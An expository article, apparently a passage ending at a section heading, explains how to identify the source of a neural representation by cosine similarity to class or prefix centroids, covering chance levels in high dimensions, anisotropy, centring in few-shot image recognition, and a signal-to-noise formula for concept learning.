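# Identifying the source of a neural representation by cosine similarity to class or prefix centroids

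## Cosine similarity and class centroids

Centroid identification is a method for identifying the source of a neural representation. A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network or a region of the brain produces for one input. Each layer of a language model produces one for a piece of text, an image network produces one for a photograph, and neuroscientists obtain one by recording brain activity at many points while a person looks at a picture. The source is whatever the researcher wants to trace the vector back to, such as the class of the object in a photograph, the person speaking in a recording, a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a user's text), or the language model that wrote a passage.

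The researcher gathers representations with known sources and averages those from each source to get its centroid. The researcher then assigns a new representation to the source whose centroid is closest to it in direction, as measured by cosine similarity. When the sources are prefixes, meaning text or learned vectors placed before an input, a prefix centroid is the average representation over many inputs that followed the same prefix.

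The procedure is older than modern neural networks, and researchers in text search call it Rocchio classification. *Vector space classification* (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2009) illustrates it with documents about China, the UK and Kenya, each represented as a vector of word weights. Documents about China have high values for words such as "Beijing" and "Mao", so their average, or centroid, does too, and a new document that uses the same words often will have a vector close to it. Computing the centroids takes one pass through the data, and each new vector needs only one comparison per source. The method is therefore very easy to run, but judging how far to trust its answer is harder.

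### The nearest-centroid rule

Write x for the representation of unknown source (the query) and c_k for the centroid of source k. The dot product x·c_k multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The length |x| is the square root of x·x. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The nearest-centroid rule picks the source with the highest cosine:

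k* = argmax over k of x·c_k / (|x| |c_k|)

The query's length |x| is the same for every centroid, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. Dividing by the centroid's length can change the ranking, because centroids differ in length. This division ensures that only a centroid's direction counts; otherwise the ranking would depend on the plain dot product, and a long centroid could rank first because of its size alone. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* conclude that centroids don't need to be rescaled before taking the cosine, since doubling a centroid leaves the cosine unchanged.

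Cosine similarity ignores the length of a centroid, which reflects how similar its members are to one another. If every representation has length 1, the squared length of a centroid is the average cosine over all pairs of its members, including each member paired with itself. A compact source therefore has a centroid of length close to 1, while a scattered source has a shorter one. Suppose a query has an average cosine of 0.5 with the members of a compact source and 0.3 with the members of a scattered source, and the centroids have lengths 0.9 and 0.5. The query's cosine similarities to the centroids are then 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.60, so the rule assigns it to the scattered source even though it is more similar on average to the members of the compact one.

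The obvious alternative is to pick the centroid at the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Expanding the square gives

|x − c_k|² = |x|² − 2 x·c_k + |c_k|²

|x|² is the same for all candidates, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest x·c_k − |c_k|²/2. Both rules use the dot product x·c_k, but the cosine rule divides it by the centroid's length, while the Euclidean rule subtracts half the squared length. The two rules always agree if all centroids have the same length.

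The cosine and Euclidean rules can disagree when the centroids differ in length. Let the centroids be A = (3, 0) and B = (1, 1), and the query q = (1, 0.3). The query's cosine is 0.96 with A and 0.88 with B, so the cosine rule picks A. The Euclidean score for a centroid c, q·c − ‖c‖²/2, is −1.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the Euclidean rule picks B. Multiplying the query by ten leaves the cosines unchanged, but the Euclidean scores become 25.5 and 12, and the Euclidean rule switches to A. Neither rule is right in general. Cosine is safer when the length of a representation reflects something irrelevant, such as how long a document is, but it discards evidence when length helps distinguish the sources.

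For two sources, the Euclidean boundary lies halfway between the centroids, while the cosine boundary always passes through the origin. The cosine rule therefore depends on where the origin lies relative to the data, so researchers often centre the representations (subtract an overall mean vector from each one) before comparing them.

Both rules reduce a source to a single point, which doesn't record how the source's vectors are spread. Manning and colleagues warn that Rocchio classification is inaccurate unless the classes are roughly spheres of similar radius. In their drawing, a document just on Kenya's side of the boundary fits the more scattered UK class better, but the rule assigns it to Kenya. Averaging also fails for a source that forms two clusters. Their example is documents about Burma, which became Myanmar in 1989. The two names produce two groups of vectors, and the centroid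 can fall between them, where there are no documents.

### What chance produces in high dimensions

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane every angle between them is equally likely. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact distribution. For two independent random directions in d dimensions, the density of the cosine ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d−3)/2), which for large d is a narrow bell curve around zero.

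The width of that curve, which is the size of a typical cosine between random directions in d dimensions, is about 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one of the two directions lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d. This is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models. Although 0.1 looks tiny, a cosine that high in 4,096 dimensions would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries.

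Averaging can make a weak signal clear if the signal is consistent. If each representation from a source is the sum of a shared part of length 0.1 and a random part of length 1, the shared part accounts for about 1 per cent of the squared length. When 100 such vectors are averaged, the shared part keeps its length of 0.1, while the random parts largely cancel and shrink to 1/√100, also 0.1. The centroid then has a cosine of about 0.71 with the shared direction, compared with 0.1 for a single representation. A new representation from the same source will have a cosine of about 0.07 with the centroid, which in 4,096 dimensions is usually enough to rank the right source above 29 unrelated ones.

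The rule picks a winner even when there is no signal. With 30 random centroids, the winning cosine should therefore be compared with the largest of 30 chance cosines, which is higher than a typical one. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the largest of N normally distributed quantities with mean zero and standard deviation σ averages at most σ√(2 ln N). Setting σ = 1/√d gives an upper bound of √(2 ln 30 / d), or 0.04 for d = 4,096. A sharper expansion in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, puts the average near 0.033. A winning cosine of 0.035 is thus about what noise alone would produce, even though it is more than twice the standard deviation of a single random cosine, 0.016.

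High cosine similarities are more likely to arise by chance when there are more comparisons and fewer dimensions. Cai and colleagues calculate that among all pairs of 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, the largest cosine can reach about 0.615.

### Anisotropy

These figures apply to vectors spread evenly in all directions around the origin, but representations from trained networks are often spread unevenly. This uneven spread, called anisotropy, can take the form of a shared mean direction, variance concentrated in a few directions, or both.

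A shared mean direction arises when every vector contains the same large component. Each representation is a sum μ + z, where μ is the overall mean and z is the part particular to that input. The cosine between two unrelated representations is then roughly |μ|² / (|μ|² + |z|²) instead of zero. If the two parts are equally long, unrelated inputs have a cosine of about 0.5. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the mean's length was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length in every set of word vectors they tested.

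This affects centroids more than single vectors, because averaging shrinks what is particular to each vector and leaves the offset μ at full length. In measurements by Brzozowski and Chung (2026, *Ablating Archetypes*), the offset accounted for almost all of the apparent similarity between centroids from k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors without using labels. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine between two centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 in the small language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DinoV2.

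A single token (a word or piece of a word) can push nearly every cosine close to 1. In an early test for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the vectors of all tokens in a text gave cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because one token near the start had activations so large that it dominated the average. Later tests left out the first position. A cosine of 0.95 with the closest centroid is therefore not evidence by itself and has to be compared with the cosines for the other centroids, which may be 0.94.

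A separate problem arises when a few directions hold much of the variance. Suppose 299 of 300 coordinates stay around 1 in size, while the last is either +100 or −100, depending on the input. The cosine of two such vectors is about 0.97 if their large coordinates have the same sign and about −0.97 if they don't, and the other 299 coordinates hardly affect it. A single coordinate with a large share of the total variance is called a dominant dimension. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) uses that share to measure the problem and calls an encoder "crowded" when it exceeds 0.01. Variance can also be concentrated along directions that don't align with any single coordinate. After subtracting the mean from 300-dimensional word vectors, Mu and Viswanath found that much of what remained lay in about eight directions.

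Uneven variance also raises the chance level, because the typical size of a random cosine depends roughly on how many dimensions the vectors effectively use. One estimate of this number is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the data. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. For centred data, the typical chance cosine is about 1 over the square root of this ratio. Vectors with 4,096 entries that effectively occupy 16 dimensions have typical chance cosines near 0.25, sixteen times the value for equal variances.

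*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses "anisotropy" only for variance that is uneven across directions, and objects to the common habit of measuring it by the average cosine between random pairs. Two examples show why. A round ball of points far from the origin has an average cosine near 1, even though its variance is the same in every direction. The average cosine is about 0 for points on a line through the origin and centred on it, although all their variance lies in one direction. The IsoScore measure depends only on the variances and runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) accordingly reports average cosine and IsoScore separately. The wider sense of anisotropy, which includes a shared direction, is still common enough to keep, as long as one says which form is meant, because subtracting the mean removes the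 shared direction but leaves the variance unchanged.

### Linear probes, nearest neighbours and the AUC

A poor result from centroids may be due more to the nearest-centroid rule than to the data, so researchers often run other classifiers on the same representations. One is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on representations to predict a label. Like the nearest-centroid rule, it computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each source, but its weights are trained to reduce errors. It can therefore reduce the influence of a noisy dominant dimension, which the nearest-centroid rule cannot do. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed probes to measure how well a linear boundary can separate classes at each layer, and found that separation improved steadily with depth in the image networks studied.

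The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) rule finds the k individual examples most similar to the query, without averaging, and takes their most common label. This lets it handle a source whose examples form several clusters. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses kNN to compare a language model's internal states with states from its training documents. The reference bank holds about 1,600 documents from each of eight source groups. For each state, the researchers find the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and calculate the share from each group.

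Many studies report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a true case scores above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can be much higher than the identification rate, because with 30 candidates the right centroid must score above all 29 others. If the scores of true and false cases follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to naming the right source among 30 only about 60 per cent of the time.

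### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a study finds that the nearest-centroid rule picks the right source for 90 per cent of representations. People use such a figure to support three different claims: that the sources differ on these data, that one can tell them apart on new data, and that the source itself causes the difference.

The weakest claim is that the sources differ, and a high score may not support even that. Suppose there are 30 sources with 100 representations each in 4,096 dimensions, but every vector is pure noise and the labels are assigned at random. If each vector is scored against centroids that include it, its cosine similarity to its own centroid is about 1/√100 = 0.1, because it is one of the 100 vectors in that centroid's sum. Its highest similarity to any of the other 29 centroids is only about 0.03, so the rule recovers nearly every label. To support the claim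 that the sources differ, a score must beat the scores that the same procedure gives with shuffled labels, known as a permutation null.

The same centroids would be right one time in thirty on fresh noise. A claim that classes are separable on new data therefore has to be tested on representations that were not used to build the centroids or to choose the layer, the rule or the preprocessing. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, a tutorial for medical and social scientists, recommends that authors not use the word "prediction" for an association without such validation. It also distinguishes a held-out part of the same dataset from an independent dataset. This distinction matters here because centroids of thirty speakers may work perfectly on further clips from the same recording session but fail on clips recorded the following week.

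Testing on new data is not enough to establish the causal claim. If each speaker used a different microphone, the speaker centroids also reflect the microphones, and the rule will keep scoring well as long as people keep their microphones. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the rule tracks the speaker or the microphone. Separating the two requires recording every speaker on every microphone or, for a language model, asking the same questions after every system prompt. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* states that its neighbour shares describe similarity within the reference bank and do not measure how much any training source contributed causally.

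Whether the network *uses* the difference is a separate causal question, which much of the literature on probes addresses. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) names the disconnect between the probe and the model under study as a main limitation, because a probe can accurately recover information that the model may not use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that spurious correlations are easy to find in high-dimensional activations, and suggests using probes only to generate hypotheses for experiments that intervene on the network. Neuroscientists have had the same debate. *Decoding the Brain* rejects the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern represents that information. A system prompt can shift a model's representations, and so cause the difference that the rule detects, without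 affecting the answer.

The next seven cases test these claims on images, brain recordings, voices, sentence encoders, characters in dialogue, system prompts and the output of different language models.

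## Few-shot image recognition: centring and vector length

Few-shot image recognition means learning to recognise a new kind of object from a handful of labelled pictures. A network first trains on many photographs of base classes. Its weights then stay fixed, and researchers use its features (the vector it produces for each image) to classify pictures of classes it didn't see in training. In the late 2010s the usual approach was meta-learning, which trains a network on thousands of small artificial recognition tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *SimpleShot*, instead used an ordinary classification network with the nearest-centroid rule. How well this worked depended on scaling the vectors to length 1 and subtracting a mean before comparing them.

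### The SimpleShot experiments

The main dataset, miniImageNet, has 100 classes with 600 small photographs each. Wang and colleagues trained their networks on 64 classes, used 16 to decide when to stop training, and kept 20 for testing. Each test task used five of those 20 classes, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Each class had one or five labelled images and 15 more to identify. When a class had only one labelled image, that image's vector served as the centroid. The researchers averaged accuracy over 10,000 tasks, which gave 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±0.2 points.

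The centroids exclude the images to be identified, and the networks never trained on those images' classes. The accuracy therefore measures how well the classes can be separated on new data, although a typical background, such as grass, may contribute to it along with the object.

The study compared raw features, length-normalised features (scaled to length 1), and features that were first centred on the mean of the base classes and then length-normalised. In each case the rule picked the centroid at the smallest Euclidean distance. For two vectors of length 1,

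|x − c|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, c)

so with one example per class, both normalised versions follow the cosine rule exactly. With five examples they follow it only approximately, because the average of five unit vectors is shorter than 1 by an amount that varies between classes.

The table shows percentage accuracy on miniImageNet for networks ranging from the four-layer Conv-4 to the 121-layer DenseNet. WRN is a wide residual network.

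| Network | One example: raw | One: normalised | One: centred, normalised | Five examples: raw | Five: normalised | Five: centred, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | 33.17 | 48.08 | 49.69 | 63.25 | 66.49 | 66.92 |
| ResNet-10 | 54.45 | 57.85 | 60.85 | 76.98 | 78.73 | 78.40 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.06 | 60.16 | 62.85 | 78.63 | 79.94 | 80.02 |
| WRN | 57.26 | 61.22 | 63.50 | 78.99 | 81.00 | 80.33 |
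| MobileNet | 55.70 | 59.43 | 61.30 | 77.46 | 78.00 | 78.37 |
| DenseNet | 57.81 | 61.49 | 64.29 | 80.43 | 81.48 | 81.50 |

Length normalisation helped every network, and Conv-4 gained almost 15 points with one example. Centring added another 1.6 to 3.0 points with one example, but with five examples its effect ranged from +0.4 to −0.7 points. The WRN's drop from 81.00 to 80.33 with five examples is well outside the margin of error. Wang and colleagues put the benefit of centring at 1–3 per cent, which fits the one-example results much better than the five-example ones.

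These were strong results for 2019. With one example on a ResNet-18, SimpleShot reached 62.85 per cent, compared with 54.16 for prototypical networks, a meta-learning method that trains a network specifically for nearest-centroid classification. On the WRN, the best meta-learning method was still ahead of SimpleShot, at 65.10 per cent compared with 63.50.

### When length is noise and when it carries the class

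Length normalisation discards a vector's length but keeps the ratios between its coordinates. If one photograph of a lion activates every feature twice as strongly as another, the two normalised vectors are identical.

Differences in raw vector length reduce accuracy especially when there is only one example per class. The Euclidean rule picks the class with the largest x·c − |c|²/2, and here |c| is the length of a single photograph's vector. A class whose only example has a very long vector will rarely be chosen, while one with a short vector will often be chosen for images from other classes. Averaging several examples makes the lengths more even, which probably explains why raw Conv-4 features gained 30 points from four extra examples per class, while normalised ones gained only 18.

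Training an ordinary classification network does little to keep the lengths of its feature vectors even. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, so doubling a feature vector doubles all these sums and, apart from constant terms, leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged. Wang and colleagues also trained Conv-4 with the loss of prototypical networks, which uses Euclidean distances between raw vectors and class centroids. With one example per class, accuracy was then 49.56 per cent for raw vectors, 49.55 for normalised vectors, and 50.12 for centred and normalised vectors. Normalisation alone did not help because training had already made the raw lengths suitable for the Euclidean rule. The large gain in the ordinary Conv-4 therefore came from correcting a mismatch between how the network was trained and how the researchers compared its vectors.

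Vector length can also distinguish classes. Suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (3, 0). Every query has the same cosine with both, so the cosine rule can't distinguish them. The Euclidean rule would make no errors if the members of each class lay close enough to their mean.

Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, found that two image networks of nearly equal accuracy differ in how much they depend on vector length. MambaOut classifies 81.5 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly and VMamba 81.3 per cent. Both produce a vector for each patch of an image and average these vectors before classifying. The longest vectors lie on the object in MambaOut but often on the background in VMamba. When Yu and Park scaled each patch vector to length 1 and gave single vectors to the network's own classifier, average accuracy was 31.5 per cent for MambaOut and 52.5 per cent for VMamba. Some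 of the errors may have occurred because the classifiers had been trained on averages of unscaled vectors. In segmentation, which labels every part of an image, removing length lowered MambaOut's score from 47.1 to 41.5, but VMamba's only from 47.9 to 47.5.

Some training methods, such as supervised contrastive learning, put nearly all the class information into the direction of the vectors. Supervised contrastive learning pulls the vectors of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that linear probes on such features do about equally well with or without length normalisation. Class means used as fixed prototypes matched ordinary linear probes on three of four datasets.

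Vector length can affect training even if the final comparison ignores it. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained text-search networks with a score that normalises the stored document but not the query. For any one query, this score ranks documents exactly as cosine does. Yet when tested with cosine, networks trained with this score did 1.6 to 3.3 points better than those trained with cosine. The query's length had changed the size of the training updates, and so the directions the networks learned. This form of training also beat both cosine and the Euclidean distance of prototypical networks in few-shot classification.

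### High cosines from a shared offset

Image features often share a large offset because many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every coordinate is then zero or positive. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) points out that this puts the origin at the corner of the region the features occupy. No two such vectors can have a negative cosine, and their mean is usually far from zero.

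Suppose the centroids are (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), which share the offset (10, 0, 0), and the query is (10.5, 0.4, 0.3). The query's cosines with the centroids are about 0.998 and 0.990. After subtracting the offset from all three vectors, the cosines are about +0.57 and −0.57. The gap is much larger, but the query is assigned to the first centroid in both cases.

To see why, write the query as x = m + u and a centroid as c = m + v, where m is the offset and u and v are short compared with it. Split u into a part along m and a part u⊥ perpendicular to it, and do the same for v. The part along m hardly changes the direction of x, so scaling x to length 1 gives approximately

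x/|x| ≈ (m + u⊥) / |m|

and likewise for c. The two scaled vectors therefore differ by about (u⊥ − v⊥)/|m|. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos, so

1 − cos(x, c) ≈ |u⊥ − v⊥|² / (2|m|²)

The numerator is the squared distance between x and c, measured perpendicular to the offset. In the example it is 0.45 for the first centroid and 2.05 for the second. Dividing by 2 × 100 gives 0.002 and 0.010, which agrees with the cosines above.

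The denominator is the same for every centroid, so the highest cosine belongs to the centroid at the smallest perpendicular distance. A large offset pushes all the cosines towards 1, but the rule still ranks centroids by distance, so high raw cosines alone do not show that identification fails. A large offset can still cause rounding errors, because the gaps between cosines shrink with the square of the offset. With an offset of 1,000 instead of 10, the two cosines would differ by less than one part in a million, and 16-bit arithmetic would round both to 1.

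An offset can mislead researchers who measure distances without separating out the part that affects the choice of class. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied encoders such as CLIP, which map images and text into the same space. Each class then has two possible prototypes, the average vector of a few images and the vector of its name. About 78 per cent of the squared distance between the two was a displacement common to all classes, which largely cancels when the rule compares classes. A standard statistical formula for mixing the prototypes treats the whole distance as error in the text. It gave the text almost no weight, and its accuracy was 8.5 points below the best mixture's. Li and colleagues attribute about a quarter of this loss to the common displacement.

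The cancellation is exact for dot products, since adding a vector s to every centroid adds the same amount, x·s, to every score. For cosines it is only approximate, because adding s changes the centroids' lengths by different amounts.

### When centring changes the ranking

Centring changes the ranking when centroids differ along the offset. The means (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction, so cosine similarity can't distinguish them. Subtracting their midpoint (2, 0) gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which point in opposite directions. Centring has moved the class information from the vectors' length to their direction.

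The ranking can also change when centroids lie at different distances from the mean. For the earlier centroids A = (3, 0) and B = (1, 1) and the query (1, 0.3), the cosine rule picks A and the Euclidean rule picks B. Adding a first coordinate of 10 to each vector gives (10, 3, 0), (10, 1, 1) and (10, 1, 0.3). The raw cosine is then 0.981 with A and 0.998 with B, so the cosine rule now picks B, as the Euclidean rule does. Subtracting (10, 0, 0) restores the original cosines, and the cosine rule picks A again. With a large offset, raw cosine depends on how far each centroid is from the mean, and centring removes that dependence.

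Centring therefore makes little difference if the offset is large and the centroids are equally far from the mean and have equal components along the offset. The distances from the mean are nearly equal for the classes a network was trained on. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes this pattern, known as neural collapse, in which the members of each class cluster tightly around their mean late in training, and the centred means approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. With C classes, the cosine between any two centred means tends to −1/(C − 1), or −0.25 for five classes. In this limit, the network's own classifier is equivalent to picking the nearest class mean.

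When each new class is represented by a single photograph, these photographs lie at very different distances from the mean, and one close to the mean will be matched with images from every class. Centring followed by length normalisation removes these differences in distance. Averages of five photographs differ less in distance to begin with, which would explain why centring helped SimpleShot with one example per class and did almost nothing with five. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

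Centring can also lower accuracy. *Laplacian Regularized Few-Shot Learning* (Ziko, Dolz and colleagues, 2020) tested SimpleShot on 227 animal species with varying numbers of labelled images per species. A ResNet-18 scored 55.80 per cent with raw features, 57.15 with normalised features, and 56.35 with features that were both centred and normalised. Two larger networks showed the same pattern, and adding centring to normalisation lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points across the three networks. Researchers should therefore use separate validation data to decide whether to centre, as they would for any other setting.

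### Removing the projection onto the task centroid

The effect of centring also depends on which mean one subtracts. SimpleShot uses the mean of the base classes, which may be a poor match for the new ones. If the network was trained on objects of all kinds and the task is to tell five birds apart, the five classes share features common to birds, and subtracting the general mean removes little of what they share.

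Xu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating the Sample Selection Bias in Few-shot Learning*, looked instead at the task centroid, the average of the class centroids in one task. They sampled 10,000 tasks, each with one example of a lion and one of a Dalmatian. Accuracy was lower and more variable when the examples lay close to the task centroid, where a small change in an example can greatly shift the boundary between the classes.

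Their remedy is to remove the direction of the task centroid from every vector. A few labelled images give only a rough estimate of that direction, so the method averages them, finds the base-class images with the highest cosine to this average, and uses a weighted mean of those images, scaled to length 1, as the direction t. Each length-normalised feature vector x then becomes

x − cos(x, t) t

which the method scales back to length 1. Centring subtracts the same vector from every representation, whereas this step subtracts a different multiple of t from each, so that nothing along t remains. In the example with an offset of 10, centring left the query with 0.5 along the offset and cosines of ±0.57. Removing the projection takes away that 0.5 as well, and the cosines become ±0.80. The price is that any class information along t disappears too. The means (1, 0) and (3, 0), which centring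 separates perfectly, would both become zero.

On miniImageNet, the method raised accuracy from 64.63 to 68.05 per cent with one example per class and from 83.50 to 84.51 per cent with five. With ten examples, the gain was only about 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues used a trained linear classifier with weight vectors of length 1, so these results show that the transformation helps cosine-based classification generally, but they don't test the nearest-centroid rule specifically.

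In tests with one labelled example per class, accuracy depended on the choice of mean. On miniImageNet, SimpleShot's centring reached 67.18 per cent and removing the projection reached 68.06. On bird species, with a network trained on miniImageNet, the untransformed features reached 47.75 per cent, SimpleShot's centring 49.68 and removing the projection 51.87. Estimating the task centroid from both the labelled images and the images to be identified raised this to 53.83 per cent, but it requires having all the unlabelled images in advance, which is impossible if they arrive one at a time.

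### Class means on current encoders

Few-shot recognition now usually starts from a large pretrained encoder. Centring and length normalisation have become routine. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) first subtract the mean of the labelled images and normalise. Nearest class means are still used where computing power is scarce, and *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) recommends them for small devices because they are simple and need little computation.

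Bensaid and colleagues use a linear probe with a penalty against overfitting for the highest accuracy. On DINOv3, an encoder trained on unlabelled images, a plain probe averages 62.0 per cent over 11 datasets with one example per class and 86.2 per cent with sixteen. These tasks are much harder than SimpleShot's because a test image may belong to any class in the dataset, and ImageNet alone has 1,000. Adding class names helps most when there are few images. With PE-Core-L, an encoder trained on images and text, a probe that uses both images and class names reaches 87.1 per cent with one example per class and 91.4 per cent with sixteen.

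Bensaid and colleagues still use centroids to measure how much a class name is worth. If x̄ is the average of n images and t is the vector of the name, the combined centroid is

(n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ)

so the name counts as κ extra images. The value of κ that gave the best accuracy was between 4 and 8 for encoders trained jointly on images and text. It was only 1 for an image encoder to which other researchers had later attached a small text component.

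Li and colleagues compared such mixtures with linear probes on ten datasets and five encoders. They chose the weight of the text using the test set, which gave the mixtures an unfair advantage. Two linear probes that used only the labelled examples still did better, by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average. Better tuning therefore can't make the mixtures match the probes, because centroids, unlike probes, can't give less weight to directions in which a class varies a lot.

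Even so, class means do well for such a simple rule. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that accuracy depends most on how much a class varies along the line joining its mean to another class's mean. If the means are a distance d apart and known exactly, the Euclidean rule errs only when an image deviates from its own class's mean by more than d/2 towards the other. If the variance along that line is s², the probability of an error is at most 4s²/d², whatever the shape of the distribution.

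Luthra and colleagues tracked s²/d² while training four kinds of network on miniImageNet without labels. The ratio fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while the total within-class spread, relative to the distance between means, fell only modestly. Images of the same class still differed a great deal, but mostly in directions that do not affect the choice between classes.

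## Concepts in visual cortex: what sets the error rate

People can learn to recognise an unfamiliar animal from one or a few pictures. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, proposed that the brain could do this with a nearest-centroid rule. In their account, each picture produces a pattern of activity in a high-level visual area, and a single downstream neuron can tell two new concepts apart if its connections reflect the difference between the concepts' average patterns. They derived a formula for the rule's error rate. The ratio s²/d² that Luthra and colleagues tracked describes the error when the class means are known exactly, while the formula from Sorscher and colleagues also covers centroids averaged from a few examples.

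Sorscher and colleagues used Euclidean distance. The cosine rule gives the same classifications when the centroids have equal length, so their results mostly apply to it too, but unequal class sizes affect the two rules to different degrees.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose classes a and b have m examples each, and a query comes from class a. Let h be half the squared distance from the query to centroid b, minus half the squared distance from the query to centroid a. The rule classifies the query correctly when h is positive. How often that happens depends on the average of h and on how much h varies from one draw of examples and query to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average of h divided by its standard deviation.

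Because h adds up contributions from many directions, it approximately follows a normal curve when the variance is spread over enough of them. The error rate for queries from class a is then

error_a = H(SNR_a)

where H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. An SNR of 0 gives an error of 50 per cent, which is chance for two classes. An SNR of 1 gives 16 per cent, 2 gives 2.3 per cent and 3 gives 0.13 per cent.

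St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, write the ratio as

SNR_a(m) = ½ (S + B/m) / √[ (1/D_a + N_b + N_ab)/m + N_a ]

Every term is relative to R_a², the mean squared distance of class a's vectors from their true centre. R_a² is the total variance of the class, and R_a is called its radius.

The signal S is the squared distance between the two true centres divided by R_a². If the centres move apart and nothing else changes, the error falls.

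The bias, B, is R_b²/R_a² − 1, the relative difference between the classes' squared radii. A centroid averaged from m examples lies at an average squared distance of R²/m from the true centre, and this adds to its squared distance from every new query. The added distance is larger for the more scattered class, so the rule too often assigns that class's members to the compact one. B is negative when class a is the more scattered.

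The dimensionality D_a is the participation ratio of class a's variances. It affects the error rate because the query and the examples deviate from the class centre independently. In a few dimensions, these deviations often align or oppose each other by chance, which makes the distance between query and centroid vary widely. In many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular, so the distance hardly varies.

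N_ab, the noise–noise overlap, measures the same kind of chance overlap between a query from class a and the examples of class b. It is zero if the two classes vary in perpendicular directions and 1/D_a if they vary in exactly the same way. Sorscher and colleagues leave this term out of their main formula because it is usually small.

The noise–signal overlaps, N_a and N_b, measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centres. N_a is S times the share of class a's variance that lies along that line. N_b is S times class b's variance along the line, again divided by R_a². N_b reflects error in the position of centroid b, so its effect shrinks as m grows. Adding examples does not reduce the effect of N_a, because it comes from variation in the query itself.

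With exact centroids, only N_a is left in the denominator, and the ratio becomes the distance between the centres divided by 2s, where s is the standard deviation of class a along the line. If the distance is 4s, the normal curve gives an error of 2.3 per cent, whereas the bound of Luthra and colleagues allows up to 25 per cent. They prove that the constant 4 in their bound cannot be lowered without an assumption about how often extreme values occur. The formula is therefore more precise because it assumes a normal curve.

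The formula also omits terms that shrink with the square of m. Kishida gives the full expression in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* and reports that, with three or more examples, the omitted terms change the error by at most a few per cent.

### A worked case with 5 and 50 examples

Suppose the two classes have the same radius, so B = 0, and S = 0.2. The distance between the centres is then only 0.45 times the radius. Suppose also that D_a = 50, N_ab = 0.003, and 1 per cent of each class's variance lies along the line between the centres, so N_a and N_b are both 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

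With five examples per class, the average is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. The variance is (0.02 + 0.002 + 0.003)/5 + 0.002 = 0.007, so the standard deviation is 0.084, the SNR is 1.20 and the error is 11.6 per cent. With 50 examples, the variance falls to 0.0025, the SNR is 2 and the error is 2.3 per cent. Exact centroids would give an error of 1.3 per cent, so 50 examples achieve most of the possible reduction.

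The table gives the percentage error for this case and for three changes to it, each made separately.

| Case | 5 examples | 50 examples | Exact centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Dimensionality of 5 instead of 50 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 per cent of the variance along the line | 27.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| Class b has a fifth less variance: queries from a | 16.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
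| Class b has a fifth less variance: queries from b | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Low dimensionality greatly raises the error rate with five examples but has no effect once the centroids are exact. Noise–signal overlap keeps the error rate at 24 per cent or above, however much data is collected. Collecting more examples will therefore help a researcher whose centroids perform badly because of low dimensionality, but will achieve almost nothing if the cause is overlap. A difference in radius splits the errors unevenly between the classes, and with five examples the rule fails on class a nearly four times as often as on class b.

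### Tests on image networks and monkey recordings

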